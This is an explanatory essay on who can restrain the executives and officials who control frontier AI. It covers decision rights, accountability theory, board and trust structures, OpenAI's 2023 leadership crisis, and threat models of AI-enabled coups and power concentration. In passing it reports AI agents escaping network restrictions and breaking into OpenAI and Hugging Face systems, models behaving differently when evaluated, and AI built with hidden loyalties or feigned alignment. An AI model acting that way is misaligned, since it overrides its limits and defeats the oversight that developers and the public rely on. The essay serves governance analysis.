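# Who should restrain the people who control powerful AI systems

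## Who controls powerful AI, and what it means to restrain them

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies, called frontier developers, train models with enormous computing power, test them, use them internally and usually then sell access to them. The controllers of powerful AI are the few executives, founders and directors who make the main decisions in this process, and the state officials who make some of those decisions from outside.

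*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Each of them can slow their own company but not the others. Restraint could come from a company's internal governance (its boards, trusts, committees and policies) or from an external check, meaning a person or body outside the company that can discover, judge, penalise or stop what it does. Whether either works depends on which decision is at stake and who has the power to make it.

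### Which decisions, and whose

The first decision is whether to start or continue a training run. The next is about internal deployment, the company's own use of a model, which can begin well before the public hears of it. The company then decides whether to release the model and, if so, which customers get which capabilities and on what terms. Military use raises all of these decisions again, with a government as the other party.

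At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts the remaining risk. This rule is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. That document also covers approval for continued development and internal use, and it refers to the same rule for details on who decides about deployment.

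Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway.

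A company can start using a model internally before it publishes an analysis of the risks. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish one after it determines that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has publicly analysed.

Decisions about who can use a model get less attention than decisions about whether to release it, though they can matter as much. OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards. Under this safeguard, the company may reserve a dangerous capability for customers it has vetted, which requires someone to decide who counts as trustworthy.

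The developer is not the only party with a say over how the military uses its AI. In February 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon about its usage policy, which, according to The Greek Courier (2026), bars the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance or for developing weapons that need no human oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to see the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth. A developer can write such limits into its terms, but a government can bargain over them like any other buyer and also makes the laws under which the developer operates.

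### Owning, voting, managing and governing

Control of an AI company can differ greatly from ownership, though people often ask who owns a company when they want to know who runs it. Anthropic is a clear example because it had to explain both to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing.

Anthropic's shareholders own the company in the sense that they have a claim on its profits. Amazon and Google are among them, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they hold a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one. Once the company lists, its seven co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. The trust elects most of the directors. None of these powers is the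 same as daily management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether to release a model, and a shareholder, founder or trustee who dislikes the decision has to work through the board or the next election of directors.

State officials can restrain a company without holding a share, vote or job in it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. Under OpenAI's mission, those beneficiaries are all of humanity. When the company proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review that lasted a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the directors of the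 new for-profit company, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests.

In that case, the state used its power on a controller. Officials are also controllers whenever a ministry, an army or an intelligence service uses a frontier model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think these programmes are the least likely to leave a public record and the most likely to do irreversible harm.

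### Accountability

Almost everyone in this debate favours accountability, a sign that the word has come to mean very little. Mark Bovens defined it narrowly enough to test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

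Bovens uses the word "may" because he requires only that consequences be possible. He argues that this possibility separates answering to someone from volunteering information. The consequence can be a fine or a prison sentence, but it can also be a ruined reputation or a veto by which the forum blocks the decision. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister.

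Much of what AI companies offer is not accountability under this definition. If a chief executive publishes a candid essay on why the company released a model, readers learn something, but they cannot require an answer to a follow-up question. This is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability but not sufficient for it, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise what is disclosed. Advice is not accountability either, because the adviser speaks before the decision and the person who decides owes the adviser no justification afterwards.

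Trust is the hardest idea to separate from accountability, because in everyday speech an accountable person is a trustworthy one. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that officials or organisations have, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call them to account. A founder may fully have the virtue and still answer to nobody. The mechanism matters because outsiders cannot see into a founder's character. Whether controllers are likely to keep such virtues once they hold great power is a separate question.

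*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use machine learning as an example of the mechanism working. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees and Congress provide forums for debate, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates this arrangement "strong" on Bovens's conditions. Software that predicts reoffending for American courts is rated only "strained", largely because its makers can claim trade secrecy and no forum exists where they must justify its errors. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's ratings. Still, the gap between the two cases has little to do with how sophisticated the software is, since a statistician could easily audit the sentencing tool if somebody had the right to demand it.

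Accountability has two weaknesses that bear directly on AI. The first is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. The release of a model follows a long series of smaller choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The second weakness is that accountability comes after the decision. Controllers who expect a harsh judgement may behave better in advance, which Bovens counts as a real benefit. But if a decision is irreversible, meaning that nobody can later undo its main effects without unacceptable sacrifices, even an excellent inquiry cannot repair the damage.

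### The principal–agent problem

A controller who has accepted a duty may still fail to carry it out. Economists and political scientists commonly describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the task and wants something slightly different.

Suppose a board of directors tells its chief executive to release a new model only if it cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. The executive's staff run the tests. Most come back clean, but two are ambiguous and one would need another month. A rival is about to launch. The executive gives the board a two-page summary saying the model "performed well across our evaluations", and the board approves the release. Nobody has lied, but the board needed to know about the ambiguous and unfinished tests, and the executive had a reason to leave them out.

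Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that these relationships are nested. Society relies on governments, governments on developers, boards on executives and users on developers. In each case, the party that knows more may also have stronger reasons to continue. Hiring an independent supervisor helps, but the supervisor is a new agent. It depends on the company for access and expertise, and outsiders will struggle to judge its work.

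The model does not cover everyone with a stake, though. A person harmed by an AI system never delegated anything to its developer, so that person is not a principal. Bovens's account is wider on this point, since a court can call a company to account without having given it any task.

### Control, and four tests of a check

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control more strictly than ordinary usage, in which it means having power over something. By their definition, control exists only if particular, named people or bodies are able in practice to notice that something is going badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, and block the action, halt it or reduce its effects "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Whoever holds this capacity must also answer for failing to use it. Warning, auditing and publishing reports do not amount to control by themselves.

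Technical control over an AI system means that someone can in fact monitor and stop it, while institutional control means that particular people are in a position to decide to stop it. An off switch is no use if the only person allowed to press it has every reason not to. Institutional control is also of little use if the system resists shutdown.

*Who Can Say No?* makes an argument and reports no experiment. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. They also concede that the theories they draw on do not show that their proposed reforms would work. The definition can be accepted without the reforms, and it provides four tests for any check on a controller, inside or outside a company.

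The first test of a check is whether the people who run it learn about the problem and can make sense of what they learn. Access to files is only part of this. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model's internals and training logs may leave an overseer misinformed.

The person checking a controller is independent if the controller cannot punish them, replace them or withhold their resources. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite NASA, where a separate team checks software on which astronauts' lives depend. The team has its own managers and its own budget because separation in one respect is not enough.

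Authority to halt is the recognised power to stop the training, use or release of an AI system, not just to advise against it. A clause in a charter is weak evidence that anyone has this power. It is better evidence if someone has used the power, or has at least tested it in front of an independent observer.

The last test is time, which limits the other three. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had full access to the system and saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July, about two months later.

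A single body need not pass all four tests. An evaluator with good information but no power can be half of an effective check if a board or regulator with power listens to it in time. The tests then apply to the two together, including how the evaluator's findings reach the body with power.

### A safety team that can object but not delay

A safety team might review a model four days before its scheduled release, find that it gives real help with dangerous biology, and object in writing. The chief executive could read the objection, disagree, and release the model on schedule.

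The team had information and four days in which a delay would still have changed the outcome. Its independence hardly mattered. It lacked the authority to order a halt, and this alone made the check depend entirely on whether the person being checked agreed.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group closely resembles this team. It reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, so it is weak on independence as well. Leadership can also decide without it. The framework explicitly denies the group the ability to "filibuster", so leadership controls how much time it gets. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still applying it on 1 September,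 when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

The arrangement has some merit. When one person decides, that person can answer for the decision, which helps solve the problem of many hands. A committee in which everyone has a veto can block good decisions too, and can leave nobody to blame for bad ones. Objections without a veto also change minds, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more telling than the number that were stopped. All of this works if the chief executive is willing to listen. The four tests are for a chief executive who isn't, or who stops listening when a competitor is ahead.

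The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has more power than the company's advisory group. Under the commitments to Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. An objection from the advisory group could therefore have force if it reached the committee before launch. The framework's rules on decision-making let the committee see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, but they do not require anyone to send it an overruled objection before the model is released. The strongest measure in the Delaware Department of Justice's list of commitments is a halt to release, and the list does not mention halting a training run or the company's internal use of an unreleased model.

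## The argument that those in control need restraint most

Most of the rules that limit AI from day to day apply to its users. A customer who asks a commercial model for help with a pathogen runs into refusals and filters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that employees of a frontier developer can use "helpful-only" models, which have few of those safeguards, and that a chief executive could demand the same access without monitoring. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society.) If their warning is right, the people with the strongest AI will face the fewest limits on how they use it.

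The argument that controllers need restraint more than anyone else has four steps:

1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, and those people could refuse.
2. AI that replaces soldiers, officials and researchers weakens this check.
3. Controllers face temptation, rivalry and commercial pressure, and nobody can verify a controller's good character or guarantee that it will last.
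4. Restraint on controllers must therefore not depend on their consent.

The people who control powerful AI systems need restraint most because their decisions have the widest effects, and because the usual remedy for misuse, intervention by someone more powerful, may not exist for them. This argument does not assume that they are worse than other people.

### The power to refuse

An army needs soldiers, a government needs civil servants and an economy needs workers, so even a dictator depends on people who might not obey. The same dependence limits lawful projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, as Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours first published in 2025. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade a lot of people that it is at least tolerable.

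People are also more likely to refuse to join a coup when they expect others to refuse. A soldier who thinks the other units will stay loyal to the constitution takes a huge risk by joining, and any plotter knows this. According to Forethought, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and assume that their colleagues are too.

People have not always refused to carry out terrible orders. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and human beings carried out the orders. Elected leaders can also avoid refusal by taking power gradually. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how officials could lose real authority over computer systems that they nominally command, draws on research showing that democracies now erode more often because executives enlarge their own powers than because of classic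 coups. Each step may be lawful or nearly so, and no soldier ever receives a plain order to overthrow the government.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, observed that earlier totalitarian regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all eventually fell. Foreign armies, not disobedient Germans, destroyed the Nazi regime, so only the Soviet collapse is much evidence for the power of refusal. This supports only the modest claim that the need for cooperation slows abuses and makes them harder to sustain but does not reliably prevent them, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

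### How AI could make refusal irrelevant

Forethought defines an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by a very small group, possibly one person, in which AI does the work that once needed human supporters. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Each of the three risk factors Forethought identifies can arise from decisions that look ordinary inside an institution.

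One risk is an AI workforce that answers to a single leader, which can arise without a plot. Suppose an army buys autonomous robots during a crisis, and the president, its lawful commander, insists that they obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. In a company, managers might reject ethical limits beyond the law as bad for productivity and replace senior engineers with AI that carries out any legal instruction.

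Such failures are hard to prevent by design because leaders have legitimate authority. An army can't use robots that refuse every doubtful order, and in a constitutional crisis the government and the courts may disagree about what is legal. Developers can train models to refuse illegitimate orders, but somebody has to decide which orders are illegitimate.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought worries most about a chief executive whose internal AI systems already do the company's research. The executive tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys products that contain one of them. Military testers would examine only the finished product, which secretly loyal systems could already have prepared for the tests.

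Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant such a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because doing so took so much technical labour. Automating that labour removes the people who would notice. Detection may also improve, but outside auditors could have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data.

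The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the best capabilities in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Fewer organisations have access as training costs rise, as the first developer to automate its research pulls ahead, or as a government merges several projects for security. Within an organisation, fewer people have access when managers restrict dangerous capabilities and when AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise need them. A group with this advantage wouldn't have to command a whole army to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

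Forethought combines all three in a fictional story about the head of a US government AI project, who replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and he asks for advice from an AI that nobody else can consult. He follows its advice and gives every later system a hidden loyalty to himself. At that stage he is trying to prevent a misuse of AI. He surrounds the White House with robots only later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

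In 2025 all of this was a forecast, and was presented as one. Each risk factor requires AI far beyond what existed then, and machine loyalty also requires armies and governments to deploy the machines. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and able to run as millions of copies, could be one or two years away or considerably further off.

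AI has gone furthest in replacing researchers. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. But writing code is different from deciding what to build, and an engineer who supervises AI can still object or resign.

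The replacement of soldiers by AI is still a forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a fully automated drone army sounds like science fiction today, but he feared it could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to resist. So the check provided by people who might refuse such orders is weakening first inside the AI companies, where outsiders can see the least.

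### Concentration without a coup

Power could also concentrate without anyone seizing it by force. Hadshar first observes that power is now widely spread, with no country accounting for more than a quarter of the world's output and no company for as much as 1%. She then describes two processes that could change this while elections and courts continued as before.

One restraint on governments is economic. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear, much as it has in some autocracies funded by oil. Amodei made nearly the same point in a passage of his January essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that democracy has a backstop because the economy cannot operate without the population.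 Workers whom nobody needs can't strike effectively, and the owner of enough computing power could turn money into labour by running more copies of a model, without recruiting or persuading anyone.

In the most extreme version of this process, a single company or country outgrows the rest of the world. If a company with 1% of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce about half of the total after seven years and 99% after fourteen. Nothing that large has ever grown that fast, and the company would have to keep its monopoly throughout. Hadshar calls all of the economic routes "quite speculative".

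In the other process, people become less able to understand what is happening and act together. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that slightly favour the companies that built them, intentionally or not. Journalists and judges, who might otherwise raise the alarm, would be using the same tools.

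Hadshar's fictional scenario shows how undramatic the result could be. A company called Apex wins three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI, and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a competitor 60% of the country's computing power for AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, voters' personal AI advisers defend the merger persuasively, and the proposal fails. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar describes an America that still holds elections, but where party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI, voters pick whoever promises the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

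Almost nobody wants this outcome, not even most people who are powerful today. Hadshar considers this the best reason to expect resistance, but she doubts that resistance will be enough to prevent it. Opponents may not recognise the change in time, or may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, and a boom could make many of them rich enough not to mind. She doesn't think any of this is inevitable, because progress could stall, or slower developers could catch up and put equally good AI in many hands.

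*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, cautions that showing that power is concentrated is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow. Anyone making this argument must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Hadshar argues that they would fail because the people who would do the correcting lose both their leverage and their information. But she calls the loss of information the least studied part of the subject, and the experts she consulted disagree about which process matters most.

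### Stronger states and competing companies

Companies have no soldiers, and a government can arrest an executive or seize a data centre. This is a good reason to doubt that a chief executive could conquer a country, but a weaker argument against restraint, since heads of state and generals also control powerful AI systems, and a state's strength makes them more dangerous.

Companies have also grown into something like states before. Amodei cites the East India Company and American firms of the late nineteenth century that captured the governments supposed to regulate them. He concludes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

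Companies and states will not necessarily oppose each other either. In his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 forecasting project, considers a company whose leaders want power for themselves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) If the leaders did not tell the president about the project, a whistleblower could prompt the White House to shut them down. If they told the president early and presented it as a matter of national security, the president would at first see the same whistleblower as a traitor. So even selfish leaders would have a reason to involve the state, which is the stronger institution and would then protect the company from scrutiny.

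Competition between developers is a more promising check. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the strongest capabilities. It also accepts that the danger is much higher with a single leading project, but thinks it remains serious with several. Developers can use models internally months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up research, those months could mean a very large gap in capability. A competitor also has no right to inspect another company's models, so it can win customers from a company whose AI is secretly loyal to its founder without discovering that loyalty.

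*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests a stricter way to judge whether competitors protect anybody. Governments sometimes divide armed force among several organisations to make a coup harder, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Dividing computing power in the same way helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Checking this is what mathematicians call a hitting-set problem, which involves listing who could block each route and looking for the smallest group that has a member on every list.

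The number of competing AI developers is a poor measure of how safe a country is from a seizure of power. Suppose a country could undo a seizure in three ways. The army could disable the hijacked systems, a court could order a data centre to cut them off, or a rival developer could help to defeat them. The country is fairly safe if blocking these routes would take three unconnected parties. But if the army, the data centre and the rival all depend on one company's security software, that company can block every route by itself, however many developers compete.

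### Temptation, rivalry and good character

Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, wrote in the January essay, after discussing authoritarian governments, that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", Axios reported. He gave as reasons that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He asked for a lot of scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves. Mowshowitz noted that Amodei listed companies only fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI and other autocracies.

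The admission deserves some weight because it runs against the interest of the person making it, but it gave nobody any power over Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this complaint about a later Amodei essay that called for slower progress. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives drive companies into a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had described this pressure himself in January, writing that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all.

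Fear, as well as money, could tempt people to abuse power. Kokotajlo used to believe that the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to build AGI first. He had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, because he expected the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt even good people. In his example, a project's leaders have made some reckless decisions under pressure and suspect that they will end up on trial if they give up power, so they ask their AI how to avoid a trial. Kokotajlo said that he was not confident in his new view, and it rests on imagined situations rather than real cases. But his example shows how people could begin to abuse power without having wanted it.

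Hadshar adds two more general reasons for doubt. People who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and people who start out with good intentions lose the incentive to look after others once their position is secure. She also says that leaders might instead take power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race, and might be unusually able and kind. Outsiders cannot tell these people apart in advance. Even if they could, a good leader can retire, fall ill or lose a boardroom fight, and the successor inherits the same systems.

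One counterargument is that leaders have a personal reason for caution, since an AI system that killed everyone would kill its makers and their families too. This might deter them more than any fine, and the argument has some weight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They have continued to build AI since signing it.

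An executive can sincerely believe that an AI system might kill everyone and still choose to build it. Suppose she thinks the risk is 5% if her company builds the system and 10% if a rival does, while the rival's chief executive believes the reverse. If each expects the other to go ahead, each has a reason to build first in order to survive, even though at least one of them is wrong about who is more careful. An executive may also accept a small risk of death in return for enormous wealth, glory or a cure for cancer, but everyone else bears that risk without having been asked.

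Fear of death is also no protection against a seizure of power, because a successful coup leaves its leader alive and in charge. The same is true of the gradual concentration of power that Hadshar describes. Self-interest might make controllers careful, but only about catastrophes that would harm them too.

A different defence is that a careful leader is better than whoever would take over if that leader stepped back. Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its good practices. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He grants that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.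 He also holds that authoritarian states must not be first to build AI.

If he is right, it would be a mistake to restrain only the most careful developer, but it doesn't follow that this developer should go unrestrained. A rule that bound every developer in a country would leave the careful one no worse off against its domestic rivals, which may be why the same essay calls for legislation. The argument about authoritarian states is harder to answer, because a domestic law does not bind them, and it is a reason to care about how much time a check takes. But one promise in the essay also shows the limits of relying on a careful leader. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would be the judge of that, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

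### If misaligned AI is the greater danger

Some critics think the focus on human villains is misplaced, because misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might take power from everyone, including chief executives. Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for playing down this risk. Mowshowitz thinks a datacentre full of AI geniuses could take over if it tried, and probably would in effect even if it didn't.

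Amodei described the agents behind the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face break-ins as acting like a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Even if misaligned AI is the greater danger, the people in control still decide whether to train an AI, how long to test it and whether to deploy it. A single executive who can overrule the safety team can risk deploying a misaligned AI as easily as attempting a coup, and others with the authority to halt the project could stop either.

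Kokotajlo also argues that concentrated control makes misalignment more likely to go unnoticed. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he expects that, by default, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the latest systems could be trusted, and a similarly tiny group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. That group would have a motive to believe that it had not been running huge risks. He thinks the most likely result is superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. Forethought points out that the two dangers can combine, because someone could stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal and then lose power to it. Hadshar notes that this prospect might deter some plotters.

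Some concentration of power might, however, make misalignment and terrorism less likely, because a sole developer with no competitors could work slowly and carefully, and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Hadshar concedes this, but replies that the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless, and that some measures, such as audits for hidden goals, help against both ambitious humans and misaligned AI. She does not claim to know whether concentration raises or lowers the other risks overall. Anyone who thinks that misalignment is much the greater danger, and that a monopoly would use its freedom to be careful, has a reason to accept more concentration than Hadshar would, but still has to explain what would keep the monopoly careful.

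### Restraint that does not need consent

A controller's voluntary promises are worth having. Forethought recommends many, including rules against helping with coups and security measures that even senior executives cannot get around. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these while trying to seize power. But it argues that most people consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, which good safeguards can prevent. The leader also has no authority to remove some other safeguards, such as government oversight. Restraint can therefore include controllers' own promises, provided that other safeguards remain when controllers change their minds.

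Outsiders might not do any better. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay wrote that there is no way to combine humanity's preferences on a large scale, and argued that if a few developers give up the decision, it will go to the president or to some badly designed vote. The commenter also saw little difference between AI that is loyal to its nice makers and AI that its nice makers chose to make loyal to humanity, since the makers have all the power in both cases. Hadshar likewise warns that closer government oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power, even as it made it harder for companies.

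This is a strong objection to transferring the controllers' power to someone else, but restraining them doesn't require a transfer. A court that can stop a company from using a model cannot use the model itself. Several bodies can each have the power to stop a model's use without any of them gaining the power to direct it, and stopping a use requires much less agreement about what humanity wants than directing one.

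Outside restraint has drawbacks, and how many are worth accepting depends partly on forecasts. In January Amodei warned that rules for a fast-changing technology often backfire, and that some people who doubt the risks may be right. If AI stalls, the rules will have caused needless delays and paperwork. But if AI replaces soldiers and officials, a country that waited for proof of the risks would have to impose checks on the people in control when they least needed its cooperation.

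Controllers' consent is also easiest to get early. Forethought observes that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want protection against a coup while none of them knows who will be able to stage one. A chief executive who might lose the race gains from limits on the winner. Once one company or government is clearly ahead, its leaders are the ones whose agreement matters, but they no longer have that reason to give it.

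## Boards, trusts and founders' votes

Every large company already has a board of directors that can dismiss its chief executive. The board also appoints the top managers, sets their pay, approves budgets and major deals, and can order the managers to delay or abandon a product. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so the chief executive answers to a board that answers to the shareholders.

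Shareholders in a frontier developer usually want it to grow, and a board they elect is unlikely to slow it down for the sake of people who own no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to solve this by letting a body with a public mission choose most or all of the directors. That body is a nonprofit at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Both companies also changed what duties the directors have and to whom they owe them.

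### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of its prospectus before the listing, gives the company's purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

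The duty is looser than it sounds, because Delaware law sets no weights for the three interests. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and avoid a decision so bad that no sensible person would approve it. After reading a frightening risk report, a board could probably defend either releasing the model or holding it back for a year. In practice, the status mostly gives directors more freedom to give up profit for safety, with much less fear of investor lawsuits.

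Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 that investors paid in Anthropic's offering, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. A person harmed by a model would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit over the harm instead. The investors who can enforce the directors' duty to the public may lose money if the directors take that duty seriously.

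A charity controls OpenAI's business, so state attorneys general also oversee the company, and they had a say in 2025. In 2023, the charity's directors tried to restrain the company's chief executive without the attorneys general.

### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested billions, and no investor could vote a director out. On 17 November four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

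The directors gave staff and investors almost no details to support their serious accusation. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many had shares to protect, since investors were about to buy employees' stock at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman was chief executive again four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

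The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It also found that they dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety. The case is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Staff who defended a popular chief executive against an unexplained accusation might behave differently if the directors could show them alarming test results.

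The episode is much better evidence about formal authority. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have governed a company without staff while Microsoft employed the same people to build the same technology, with no nonprofit above them. The employees' power to refuse, which is supposed to restrain a leader who depends on them, instead protected the chief executive from the board.

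The board also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors will find it difficult to build a case against a chief executive who supplies their information, and even harder to explain that case publicly within a few days.

### OpenAI after 2025

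OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares. Stokel-Walker reports that California's attorney general secured a memorandum of understanding that matches the Delaware commitments on the foundation's power to choose the directors and its safety committee's power to halt a release.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks this protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to restrain a business they help to run. Aprill remarked that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and the foundation's own wealth rises with the company's share price.

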